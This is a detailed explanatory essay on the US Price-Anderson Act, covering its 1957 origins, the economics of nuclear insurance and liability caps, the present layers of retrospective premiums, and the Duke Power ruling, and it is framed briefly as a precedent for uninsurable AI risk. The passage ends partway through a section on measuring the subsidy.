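# The Price-Anderson Act as a precedent for uninsurable AI risk

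## Why did Congress step in to insure nuclear power in 1957?

The Price-Anderson Act is a US federal law that settles in advance who pays if a nuclear reactor harms the public. Congress passed it in 1957 as an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024. It requires reactor operators to show that they can pay claims, normally by buying private insurance, and it sets a liability cap, a legal limit on the total damages that victims can recover for one accident. The original act also committed public money to losses above the insurance. It is named after its sponsors, Representative Melvin Price of Illinois and Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico. The act comes up in arguments over AI liability because companies that train the most capable AI models may face the same kind of exposure, a possible loss larger than any insurer will cover.

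### The liability problem after 1954

Before 1954, the federal government owned every reactor in the country and was responsible for any accidents. The 1954 Act ended that monopoly by letting private firms build and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the technology. The Act offered those firms no help with accidents and, if anything, shifted risk towards them. *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), points out that firms using the government's nuclear material had to free the government from liability for any damage the material caused.

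Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, had warned Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy during the 1954 hearings that a major accident could cost more than the entire assets of any contractor or insurance company. The committee took no action, partly because nobody would need insurance until the first private reactor started up, which was years away.

By 1956 utilities were threatening to hold back their reactor projects over the lack of insurance. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, had told the committee a year earlier that a lack of insurance would not delay its planned reactor. But at a closed seminar in March 1956, its president, Hudson Searing, said the company would build the reactor but would not put fuel in it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even begin construction.

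These were interested parties, and not everyone believed them. Representative Chet Holifield of California complained that companies which had campaigned for private nuclear power were now "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for an incentive. In January 1956, a panel commissioned by the Joint Committee reported that a lack of insurance could not delay any project for another two or three years, and it called a federal insurance programme a threat to private enterprise. The AEC still came to accept the industry's view, though probably the only way to test the industry's threat was to wait and see whether the reactors got built.

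### Why private insurers could not carry the risk

Nuclear reactors fell short on most of the conditions that let an insurer carry a risk comfortably. The insurer needs many independent exposures, and it must be able to calculate the odds of a claim, tell when a loss has happened and how big it is, and charge a premium that customers will pay.

One difficulty was the small number of reactors. An insurer with 100,000 drivers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, expects 1,000 claims, and the actual number typically differs from that by only about 31. The law of large numbers makes the insurer's total claims fairly predictable, even though each driver's are not. In 1956, the United States had three large power reactors planned or under construction, too few for losses to average out. Either nothing would go wrong and the insurer would keep the premiums, or one accident would wipe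 out decades of them.

Insurers could spread the risk of each reactor over many companies. American Nuclear Insurers, the present-day descendant of the first of these arrangements, describes its pool as a small number of exposures shared among a large number of insurers. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, Butler's 1959 paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, reports that one pool, with 141 member companies, offered $46.5 million of liability cover per reactor, and a second, with 105 members, offered $13.5 million. Together they offered $60 million, at a time when Butler estimated that the most any customer could otherwise buy was $20 million or less. But the larger pool expected to collect only $500,000 to $1 million in premiums in 1959, so a single full payout would have used up at least 46 years of premiums at that rate.

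The odds were worse than unknown, since the experts disagreed by orders of magnitude. At the Joint Committee's request the government produced a study of the worst that could happen, the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (March 1957). People usually call it WASH-740, or the Brookhaven report, after the laboratory whose staff did most of the work. They imagined a typical power reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, assumed the worst possible accident, and estimated the harm from the radioactive material that escaped. As Butler summarises the results, deaths ranged from none to 3,400, injuries from none to 43,000, and property damage from about $500,000 to $7 billion. (In a 1965 update, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the top figures rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion.)

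The AEC judged such an accident extremely unlikely, but its acting chairman conceded in his covering letter that some experts would not estimate the probability at all. Those who did gave figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. If every such accident cost the full $7 billion, the fair annual premium for complete cover would be between $7 and $70,000 per reactor, and a utility could easily afford even the top of that range. The obstacles to insurance were that nobody could say what the average cost was and that no insurer had $7 billion to pay out after an accident.

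Butler wrote that setting prices in these conditions was largely a matter of "flying by the seat of your pants." The pools' committees looked for comparisons among things of huge value that rarely suffer a loss, such as New York's suspension bridges and the big ocean liners, but learned nothing conclusive. They also looked at what banks charged for a stand-by loan, a promise to lend money if the customer ever needs it. At those rates, a $60 million promise would cost between $150,000 and $300,000 a year. The highest price the pools had quoted for $60 million of cover on a large power reactor was $364,000, which looks much more like rent on capital than an estimate of danger. Utilities could afford it, so reactors passed the test of an affordable premium, but only for the first $60 million.

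Insurers also struggled to tell when a loss had occurred. Fire damage is obvious at once, but radiation can cause leukaemia years later, or genetic damage that appears only in the next generation. Since people get leukaemia for other reasons too, medical witnesses would disagree about the cause. Nor could the pools find a dependable definition of a single nuclear "incident". They therefore wrote policies with one total limit for as long as the policy ran, and counted the cost of investigating and fighting claims against that limit.

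### Why ordinary policies exclude nuclear damage

The pools created a new problem for their members. An insurer that had pledged $500,000 to a pool might also have sold ordinary liability policies to the reactor's designer, its pipe supplier and the haulier that moved its fuel. One accident could bring claims on the pledge and all of those policies at once. Insurers call this doubling up. It is an example of correlated losses, which strike many policies together, so holding more policies gives no protection. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, were in an even worse position because they covered all of these companies.

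Insurers responded by excluding nuclear damage from their other policies. From 1 March 1958 they attached a nuclear exclusion to business liability policies, and from 1 June they began adding a shorter version to family car and personal liability policies. With these exclusions in place, reinsurers were willing to back the pools directly, and they supplied about 30% of the capacity. According to Butler, the large limits would have been impossible otherwise.

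Insurers also exclude nuclear damage from home insurance. A family living downwind of a damaged reactor therefore cannot claim on its own policy and must rely on the reactor's insurance and any further coverage the law provides. If that money runs out, the family may have no other insurer to claim from. The exclusions made the insurance pools possible, but they also made the size of the liability cap matter much more to people living near a reactor.

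### The 1957 bargain

By the spring of 1956, nearly everyone agreed that the government should cover liability above the $60 million, but they disagreed about how much. The AEC's staff wanted an indemnity (a promise to pay another party's liabilities) with no limit. They argued that nobody had a sound basis for choosing a limit, and that one set too low could leave victims without full compensation. The insurers preferred an indemnity to any scheme in which the government sold insurance in competition with them.

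Anderson, a former insurance executive, still wanted a dollar limit on the government's indemnity because he doubted that Congress would sign what he called "a blank check". Mazuzan and Walker trace the figure to the committee's staff director, James Ramey, who suggested $500 million only because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

In June 1956 the AEC told the committee that a complete release of radioactive material from a reactor generating 200,000 kilowatts of electricity might cause between $180 million and $900 million in property damage. Of the three large plants then expected, one was that size and another was bigger. The committee kept the $500 million figure it had already chosen, and kept it again after the $7 billion estimate arrived in March 1957.

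In 1956, Democrats were also pushing a separate bill under which the government would build reactors itself. Republicans defeated that bill in the House, and the Democratic leadership then declined to bring the indemnity bill to a vote, so it failed for reasons that had little to do with insurance. The House passed the indemnity bill on 1 July 1957 and the Senate passed it on 16 August, with little controversy according to the reference publisher EBSCO. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September.

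The arrangement worked like this:

| Damage from one accident | Who paid under the 1957 Act |
|---|---|
| First $60 million (large power reactors) | The operator's private insurance |
| Next $500 million | The federal government, under its indemnity |
| Anything above $560 million | Nobody had a legal duty to pay; a court would divide the available money among victims, and Congress could vote more |

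The protection covered the operator and anyone else who might be liable, including designers, suppliers and, in an example insurers liked to use, the owner of an aeroplane that crashed into the reactor. Congress offered the indemnity for licences issued up to August 1967. The full $560 million equalled 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. The sums and layers have changed considerably since.

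Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, says the law was meant to guarantee money for people harmed in a nuclear accident and to cap the industry's liability so that private nuclear power could grow. Brown, writing for a group of nuclear contractors with an interest in renewal, calls protecting the public the principal purpose. The record of 1954 to 1956 suggests a different order of priority, since industry asked for relief first. The argument that the public needed protection just as much gained its force from a report by Columbia University lawyers in March 1956, after the campaign for a bill was well under way. Both aims made it into the statute, and it is fair to judge the law by both.

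### What limited assets do to safety

The two aims can conflict, because a firm that does not have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Holifield made this objection in his dissent from the 1956 bill, arguing that it would encourage private companies to take undue risks with public safety. He pointed out that hard-headed insurers had refused to cover reactors in full.

But even where no law limits a firm's liability, nobody can collect more than the firm owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis and uses a nuclear utility as its running example.

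Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. An accident does damage *L*. The law imposes strict liability, meaning that the firm owes for the harm it causes whether or not anyone proves it was negligent. Society as a whole does best if the firm picks the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

The firm, however, can lose no more than its assets, *A*. If it cares only about its average costs, it minimises

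*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*L*, *A*),

where min(*L*, *A*) means whichever of the two is smaller.

If a firm with $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, a safety measure that halves that chance cuts society's expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, so it is worth $50 million to society. But it cuts the firm's expected payment only from $10 million to $5 million. The firm will therefore reject the measure at any price above $5 million, even though society would gain from it at any price below $50 million. Shavell adds that such a firm will be too willing to enter a dangerous business and too reluctant to buy insurance, because much of the premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims.

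That second prediction does not fit the history well. The model implies that utilities in 1956 should have been too willing to build, but they balked. This is probably because they were averse to risk, while the simple version of the model assumes they were indifferent to it. A profitable utility does not want to stake the whole company on one plant, however small the chance of disaster. General Electric had even less reason to take that chance, since it would be risking all its other businesses for one product line. Fear of ruin can stop a firm from building, but a firm that does build still leaves harm beyond its own assets out of its calculations.

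One remedy is to make firms insure. Shavell shows that this works if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and price accordingly, because the premium then puts the full expected loss back on the firm, which takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't see this, full cover weakens the firm's incentive to take care, because the insurer bears the loss and the premium is the same however careless the firm is. This problem is called moral hazard. His example is the training of reactor operators, which an insurer would find much harder to check than safety equipment. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) reaches the same mixed conclusion about compulsory cover, and warns that minimum asset requirements can shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate.

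Another way to raise the stakes is a bond, which here means money a firm would lose if its activity caused harm. This gives others a reason to trust the firm to be careful. In the example, each extra dollar the firm would actually forfeit brings min(*L*, *A*) closer to *L*.

The 1957 Act moved that quantity the other way. For the same $10 billion accident with the same 1% chance, the original law protects the operator's assets from the public's claims, and the only private money at risk for harm to outsiders is the insurers' $60 million. Halving the chance of an accident is still worth $50 million to society, but it saves the insurers only $300,000 in expected claims. Some of that saving would reach the operator through its premium, because the insurers inspected reactors and charged more for poor containment or a site near a city. Any other incentive to spend money on safety had to come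 from the AEC's licensing rules and the operator's wish to protect its own plant.

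## Who pays for a reactor accident under the Act?

The 1957 Act provided $500 million of public money on top of the operator's insurance. Contributions from the other reactor operators have since replaced that public money for large power reactors, meaning those able to generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity. Every commercial reactor now running in the United States is that large. The liability cap, once a figure chosen by a committee, now equals the sum of the insurance and the operators' contributions. In 2025 it was about $15.5 billion per accident, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge that applies only in the worst cases.

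### The primary layer

If a reactor releases radioactive material and a family nearby has to leave home, the family can claim on the reactor's insurance policy. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that still sells this cover, pays first. This primary layer is limited to $500 million for the whole site, regardless of how many reactors it has.

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing from the AEC. That is 0.22% of the sum insured, compared with 0.6% in the pools' highest quote in the 1950s.

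The Act, part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires operators of large reactors to carry the most liability insurance that private sources offer at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. The required amount, now $500 million, is therefore not fixed in the statute and rises when insurers offer more. It last rose, from $450 million, on 1 January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Operators may use their own resources instead of a policy, but they have always bought insurance.

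Some of this money comes from the nuclear industry itself. American Nuclear Insurers gets much of its capacity from its member companies and some from nuclear pools abroad, but it also buys a significant amount of reinsurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the US utilities it insures.

The policy covers injury, illness, death, property damage and evacuees' living expenses. The fees of lawyers who defend against claims also come out of the $500 million, so victims may not receive the full amount. The policy does not cover the wrecked plant, for which the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate on-site property insurance at each reactor site.

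### Retrospective premiums

If claims from an accident anywhere in the industry exceed the $500 million primary layer, every operator of a large reactor owes a payment called a retrospective premium. Operators pay an equal share of the excess for each large reactor they run, up to a maximum per reactor. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* set that maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor per accident and allowed the industry's insurers to collect no more than $24,714,000 of it in any one year.

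The size of the pool depends as much on the number of reactors as on the premium for each. In 2025 the NRC counted 95 reactors in the scheme: 94 in operation, plus San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which has closed but remains in the pool. Their maximum premiums total $15.0 billion. The NRC has been letting operators of closed reactors leave as they dismantle their plants, and at current rates each departure reduces the money available to victims of an accident elsewhere by $158 million.

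Operators keep the money for this second layer until an accident requires it, though people sometimes describe the layer as a $15 billion fund. Each year operators must show the NRC that they could pay. They can do this with a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan facility or government securities held in escrow, or simply by filing certified accounts showing that they could raise the cash within three months.

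If an operator still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a lien on all the operator's property and eventually revoke its licence. No accident has yet produced claims above the primary layer (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025), so these powers are untested.

### Two accidents, worked through

The table shows who would pay for two hypothetical accidents at one large reactor, ignoring legal costs.

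| | $10 billion of damage | $30 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums from 95 reactors | $9.5 billion ($100 million each) | $15.0 billion ($158 million each) |
| 5% surcharge on those premiums | None | $0.75 billion ($7.9 million each) |
| Left unpaid | None | $13.7 billion |

In the $10 billion case, the scheme covers all the damage, but slowly. The yearly limit means the 95 reactors together owe at most $2.3 billion in the first year. With the insurers' $500 million, that makes about $2.8 billion, less than a third of the damage. Each reactor would need just over four years to pay its $100 million share.

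To speed up payment, the statute requires the NRC to ask Congress for money or borrow it from the Treasury if the yearly limit leaves too little to pay valid claims. The operators' later payments repay the advance with interest. But Congress has to approve the money either way, so the family's wait could depend on a vote. The NRC can also charge an operator less in a given year if the full amount would cause undue financial hardship to the company or its customers, though the operator still owes the difference later, with interest.

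The operator that caused the accident pays the same $100 million per reactor as every other operator. If it owns only one reactor, it bears 1% of the damage to the public from a $10 billion accident, the insurers bear 5%, and the other operators bear 94%. Under the 1957 Act, a safety measure that halved a 1% chance of such an accident saved private parties only $300,000 in expected payments. Under the present rules it saves them the full $50 million, of which $47 million goes to the other operators, $2.5 million to the insurers, and only $500,000 to the operator that has to pay for the measure. The other operators therefore have a strong reason to care how that operator runs its plant, while its own reason is still weak, apart from its wish not to lose the plant.

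In the $30 billion case, the two layers provide $15.5 billion and leave $14.5 billion unpaid. Once claims and approved legal costs together exceed both layers, operators owe a surcharge of up to 5% more for each reactor. The surcharge can go towards claims or legal costs, although some accounts describe it as a charge for legal costs alone. It reduces the shortfall to $13.7 billion. At the permitted yearly rate, the operators would still be paying in the seventh year.

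A court would probably not just divide the money in proportion to losses, which would give each victim about 54 cents on the dollar. Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the insurers and operators can pay out only 15% of the available money, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The NRC must then propose a plan for dividing the rest. The plan has to set priorities among claimants and set aside money for illnesses that have not yet been diagnosed, so a person with a damaged house might wait, or get less, because someone else may develop cancer in twenty years. Congress has promised to consider compensation above the cap, but victims have no right to a particular sum.

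Both examples involve a single reactor. Retrospective premiums are due for each accident, so the total rises with the number of accidents. The Congressional Research Service estimates that severe releases from three reactors at one site would raise the liability limit to $47.8 billion, counting the industry's premiums three times and the site's insurance once. The premiums for each reactor in the country could then total almost $500 million. The NRC may reduce the yearly instalments if more than one accident happens in the same year.

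### Why suppliers do not pay

As in 1957, the operator's cover extends to anyone who may be legally liable for the accident, whether or not they have any connection with the plant. Insurers call this "omnibus" cover. The family's lawyer therefore has little need to sue the reactor's designer, the maker of a faulty valve or the maintenance contractor as well as the utility. The effect is called channelling, because the cost of every claim goes to the operator, whoever was at fault.

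After a reactor partly melted down at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the scheme protected each of the plant's owners and the companies that had supplied design, engineering, maintenance and equipment. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the NRC, gives this example.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a valve maker can still be legally responsible for a reactor accident, but the operator's insurers, and then the retrospective premiums, pay what the valve maker owes the public. The cap applies to the combined liability of everyone responsible. This arrangement removes the fear that Francis McCune raised on behalf of General Electric in 1954. It also means that a supplier whose part fails does not lose money to public claims, although it may lose customers.

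Channelling saves the family years of argument over which company's mistake mattered most. It also means suppliers don't each have to buy cover for the same accident, a duplication that alarmed insurers in the 1950s.

### Waived defences and strict liability

The Act makes reactor operators waive certain defences in advance, but the waivers take effect only after a serious release that the NRC has formally declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Summaries of the Act often describe this arrangement, not quite accurately, as strict liability.

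To make that declaration, the NRC has to find that a substantial amount of radioactive material or radiation has escaped beyond the site, and that the release has caused or will probably cause substantial damage to people or property offsite. The waivers are terms in the operator's insurance policy and in its agreement with the NRC. Congress authorised them in 1966 because many states did not yet have strict liability for nuclear accidents.

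After a declaration, the family has to prove that it suffered an injury or property damage, how much money it lost, and that the release was the cause. It does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Arceneaux and colleagues call this essentially a system of strict liability, which is a fair description for a claimant in this position.

In some ways the waivers go further than strict liability. An operator cannot argue that the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm, or claim the legal immunity of a charity or a government body. It also cannot object that a claim is too old if the claimant sues within three years of when they knew, or reasonably could have known, about the injury and its cause. This last waiver matters most for cancer, but it originally applied only for ten years after the accident, which would have shut out many of the people it was meant to help. Congress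 extended the period to twenty years in 1975 and removed the outer limit in 1988.

Operators can still refuse to pay for losses that a claimant could have avoided by taking reasonable steps, for injuries that people deliberately bring on themselves, and for harm to someone who intentionally and wrongfully caused the accident. The waivers also do not help claimants prove that a particular leak caused a particular person's leukaemia, and proving this kind of link is the hardest part of many radiation cases.

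The Act differs from true strict liability when a release is too small for a declaration. The law of the state where the accident happened then applies, unless it conflicts with the Act. Almost all states have now adopted strict liability, but the family may not benefit from it. Most federal courts that have considered the question have followed the Third Circuit, the appeals court that handled the Three Mile Island litigation, which held that an operator's duty of care is to keep within the federal limits on radiation doses.

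In those courts, a claimant who shows that a leak from the plant did harm must also show that the operator broke a dose limit. A minority of courts have allowed other tests, such as ordinary state negligence law or the NRC's guidance that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Claimants prefer these tests because they leave more room to argue that the operator should have done better.

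### Federal courts and punitive damages

The Three Mile Island accident led to more than 150 separate cases in various courts. In 1988 Congress responded by giving jurisdiction over claims from any nuclear accident to the federal court for the district where it happened. Claimants can still file in a state court, but a defendant or the NRC can have the case moved to the federal court. The change applied even to cases already under way. A single court can combine similar claims and track the total against the cap, which would be difficult if dozens of state judges were making awards from the same limited funds.

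The law on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant, is less settled. The 1988 amendments forbid courts to award them against anyone for whom the United States "is obligated to make payments" under an indemnity agreement covering the accident. That wording made sense under the 1957 arrangement, because taxpayers would otherwise have paid the penalty for the operator's misconduct. It fits the present arrangement badly, because large reactors still have indemnity agreements with the NRC but private money now covers all liability up to the cap.

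The ban on punitive damages might protect everyone who has signed an indemnity agreement with the government, or only those for whom the government would actually have to pay. Under the second reading, the operator of a large reactor could face punitive damages for an accident that the private layers fully covered. Arceneaux and colleagues recommended that Congress clarify which reading applies, but Congress renewed the Act in 2024 without changing the wording.

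### How the operators replaced the government

The government took 17 years to withdraw. In 1965 Congress decided that federal indemnity would shrink by a dollar for each dollar of extra private insurance, which kept the total at $560 million. In 1975 it added the retrospective premiums, at no more than $5 million per reactor. Each new reactor then replaced another $5 million of public money. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the premiums reached $400 million and private insurance supplied the other $160 million, so together they covered the full $560 million. From then on, each new reactor raised the cap by $5 million.

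This arrangement benefited taxpayers, but until 1988 it served accident victims poorly. The cap stayed at $560 million from 1957 to 1988 while prices rose, so its real value fell by about 70%. The figures in this table come from Arceneaux and colleagues.

| | Private insurance | Maximum premium per reactor | Federal indemnity | Cap | Cap in 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million | $5 billion |
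| November 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | None | $560 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1988 | $200 million | $63 million | None | $7.3 billion | $15.9 billion |
| October 2020 | $450 million | $131 million | None | $13.4 billion | $13.4 billion |

(The caps for 1988 and 2020 include the surcharge.)

The 1988 renewal raised the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, payable at up to $10 million a year. It also created the surcharge and required the NRC to adjust the maximum premium for inflation at least every five years. Congress chose $63 million as a compromise between paying victims more and not overburdening the industry. It noted that the sum was less than a third of the total premiums an average utility would pay over a reactor's 40-year life. So the new cap reflected what Congress thought the operators could afford. Like the $500 million of 1957, it was not based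 on an estimate of what an accident would cost.

The 2005 renewal raised the maximum premium again, to $95.8 million. It also raised the yearly limit to $15 million and linked that limit to inflation too. Even so, the cap was worth less in 2020 than in 1988. The inflation adjustment maintains the value of each reactor's contribution but doesn't replace the contributions lost when reactors close, and the number in operation fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

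Congress renewed the Act for 20 years in 2005. In March 2024, as part of a large spending bill, it extended the Act by another 40 years, to the end of 2065, and made few other changes to it. The expiry date matters mainly to companies planning new reactors, because a reactor that already has Price-Anderson cover keeps it for as long as it operates.

### Who still has a federal indemnity

The largest remaining federal promise to pay covers contractors that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy, including its weapons plants and laboratories. The department agrees to pay their liability to the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, a limit last adjusted for inflation in 2023. The 2024 renewal raised the separate limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion. These contractors generally don't have to buy nuclear insurance, so the government would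 in effect pay from the first dollar.

Brown, writing for the contractors, argues that most of them could not risk doing the work without this promise. That may well be true, but the promise leaves a contractor with even less money at stake than a utility has. The law tries to make up for this by letting the department fine contractors for breaking safety rules and by subjecting their directors and employees to criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. For non-profit contractors, the fines cannot exceed the management fee under the contract.

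For reactors licensed by the NRC, who pays depends on the type of reactor and who runs it. Universities and other non-profit educational institutions with research reactors need no insurance. They pay the first $250,000 of claims, and the government covers up to $500 million above that. The government also covers federal agencies with an NRC licence for up to $500 million, starting from the first dollar of claims.

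Commercial reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity also keep an arrangement close to the 1957 one. They buy a modest amount of insurance and owe no retrospective premiums, the government adds up to $500 million, and total liability is capped at about $560 million. For reactors that produce more than 10 megawatts of heat, the NRC sets the insurance at $185 per kilowatt of heat, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how many people live nearby. The result must fall between $4.5 million and $74 million.

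A reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat in a thinly populated area would need $18.5 million of insurance. The government would promise to cover up to $500 million beyond that, for a statutory fee of $30 a year per megawatt of heat, or $3,000 a year. A commercial reactor producing between 1 and 10 megawatts of heat needs only $2.5 million of insurance.

### Small and advanced reactors

These rules for small reactors used to matter mainly to a few research and test facilities. They matter more now because several companies want to sell small reactors in large numbers, and a developer can face very different terms depending on whether its design is above or below the 100-megawatt threshold.

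In 2005 Congress allowed two or more reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each to count as one for insurance purposes if they share a site and total no more than 1,300 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors. It would owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, after a severe accident anywhere in the industry, instead of $995.6 million without the 2005 change.

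A plant whose reactors are each below 100 megawatts stays out of the industry's shared insurance pool. A NuScale Power design would put up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Together they could generate 462 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized conventional reactor. Because each reactor is below the threshold, a single policy of up to $74 million could cover the whole plant, and federal indemnity would bring the total to $560 million. People living near a conventional reactor of the same output would have up to $16.3 billion to claim against, about 29 times as much. The insurance rules do not require anyone to show that accidents at the smaller units would do less damage, though they might well.

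In their 2021 report, Arceneaux and colleagues saw no need for Congress to change the Act for new technologies, because the NRC could already adapt its own rules. The NRC has since been studying whether reactors under 100 megawatts should carry more coverage. In March 2026 it extended its coverage rules to reactors licensed under Part 53, its new framework for advanced designs, but as of August it had not changed the amounts for small reactors.

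The rules may also change for microreactors, the smallest commercial designs. In April the NRC (2026) proposed a separate licensing route for them, called Part 57, to allow "safe, high-volume deployment". The Price-Anderson rules are among the regulations due for amendment, according to *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026), a list kept by the Health Physics Society, the professional body for radiation safety specialists. If the present amounts stayed in place, a company could put hundreds of these reactors into service, each with a few million dollars of private insurance and a federal indemnity of up to $500 million per accident. This would restore for microreactors the public guarantee that ended for large plants in 1982.

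## What happens above the cap, and how large is the subsidy?

Once an accident at a large reactor has used up the insurance, the retrospective premiums and the surcharge, nobody is legally required to pay for the remaining damage, which is $13.7 billion in the $30 billion example. Congress has promised only to review the accident and act. Many descriptions of the Act wrongly add a third layer, in which the federal government pays the rest. Even the Congressional Research Service, in an otherwise careful summary, writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor operators against awards above the limit, but large reactors have no such indemnity.

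### What Congress has promised

Under the U.S. Code, the NRC indemnifies only those operators it requires to carry less than $560 million of financial protection. Large reactors must carry far more than that, counting retrospective premiums, so the NRC does not indemnify them. If damage at one of them exceeds the cap, Congress has committed itself to take whatever action it finds necessary "to provide full and prompt compensation to the public". It has set aside no money for this, and the Act does not specify a source.

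Under the Act, once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for raising the money, and at least one plan for paying all valid claims in full. The suggestions may include a tax on the nuclear industry or on anyone else. The Act also lets Congress charge operators more than their retrospective premiums, so the cap limits what a court can make them pay but does not protect them from a later tax.

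The Senate then considers the plan under a fast-track procedure. If a committee has not acted on it after 20 days, any senator who favours it can move to take it from the committee, and debate on the plan itself is limited to ten hours. The plan counts as approved only if the Senate passes a resolution within 60 days of continuous session. The House has no matching timetable, although a joint resolution needs its agreement too.

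One Congress cannot force a later one to spend money, so people living near a reactor have only a political promise of compensation above the cap, with no legal claim to it. Congress would probably pay something, because the political pressure after such a disaster would be intense. But in 1988 it still regarded the problem as unsolved and told the President to appoint a commission to study how to compensate victims fully.

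### The challenge in Duke Power

In 1973 forty people living near two nuclear plants that the Duke Power Company was building in North and South Carolina sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. The Carolina Environmental Study Group and the Catawba Central Labor Union were also plaintiffs. One of the plants was about 17 miles from Charlotte, a city of nearly 300,000 people.

No accident had happened, so the plaintiffs had to show that the Act was already harming them. They argued that without the Act there would be no plants, and so no warmer lakes or small radioactive releases from normal operation. Their evidence came from the industry, which had told Congress in 1956 and again in 1975 that companies would pull out without protection. Duke's vice-president, W. S. Lee, testified that he would recommend going ahead without the Act but was unsure whether suppliers and investors would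 agree.

In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the trial judge, McMillan (1977), ruled for the plaintiffs. Most of the evidence at his four-day hearing was about the odds and consequences of an accident. The government relied on the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified that the study was too optimistic about meltdowns by a factor of about ten. McMillan declined to choose between them ("The court is not a bookie") and found it enough that an accident costing more than $560 million was a real possibility.

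He held that the cap deprived victims of due process because it bore no rational relation to their potential losses. He also thought that a low ceiling weakened the incentive to take care, although he accepted that a meltdown would devastate the company's own finances. In his view, victims got very little in exchange for the limit. Operators had waived the defence that they had not been negligent, but North Carolina's courts already imposed strict liability for activities such as blasting and would probably have done the same for reactors. The law also limited what airline passengers could recover, but they could avoid the risk by not flying, an option that people living next to a reactor did not have. Finally, he found a breach of equal protection, because the victims would bear the losses from a technology that benefited everyone.

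The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Six justices upheld the cap. The other three agreed that the suit had to fail, but would have dismissed it without deciding whether the cap was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the six, treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He admitted that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, since nobody could know how large the losses would be. He still thought $560 million was permissible, because experts considered an accident with larger losses extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred.

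Burger relied on that promise again when he held that the Act gave victims a fair substitute for their ordinary right to sue. As evidence that Congress would keep it, he noted that Congress had voted relief, without having promised any, after a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City in 1947 and after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976. These examples are less reassuring than he suggested. Congress did not pass the Texas City relief act until 1955. The federal government had also run the fertiliser programme and built the dam, so it had more reason to feel responsible than it would after an accident at a private utility's reactor.

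The Court did not hold that victims could enforce the promise, but it left them a possible claim under the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the government when it takes their property without compensation. Price-Anderson had not removed that remedy, but the justices declined to decide whether a reactor accident would count as a taking.

Burger also compared what victims would receive with and without the Act. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the country's largest utilities, could pay only about $200 million in damages before becoming insolvent. With the $140 million of private insurance then available, victims could have recovered about $340 million, compared with the $560 million that the Act guaranteed. On those figures, victims of a very large accident were better off with the Act.

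That comparison makes the cap look too good, because Congress could have required the same $560 million and left the operator liable for anything beyond it. The plaintiffs argued that a fairer plan could give victims all the Act's benefits. In its equal protection discussion, the Court dismissed other ways of spreading the risk as speculation. That may be enough to show that Congress did not act irrationally, but it is a weak argument that a cap was the best policy.

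### How to measure the subsidy

The cap is a subsidy because it lets operators leave part of their expected losses to somebody else. If Congress keeps its promise, taxpayers or the industry will pay. Otherwise, the victims will. In either case, the simplest measure of the yearly subsidy for one reactor is

*p* × *E*,

where *p* is the chance that the reactor has an accident costing more than the cap in a given year, and *E* is the average amount by which such accidents exceed it.

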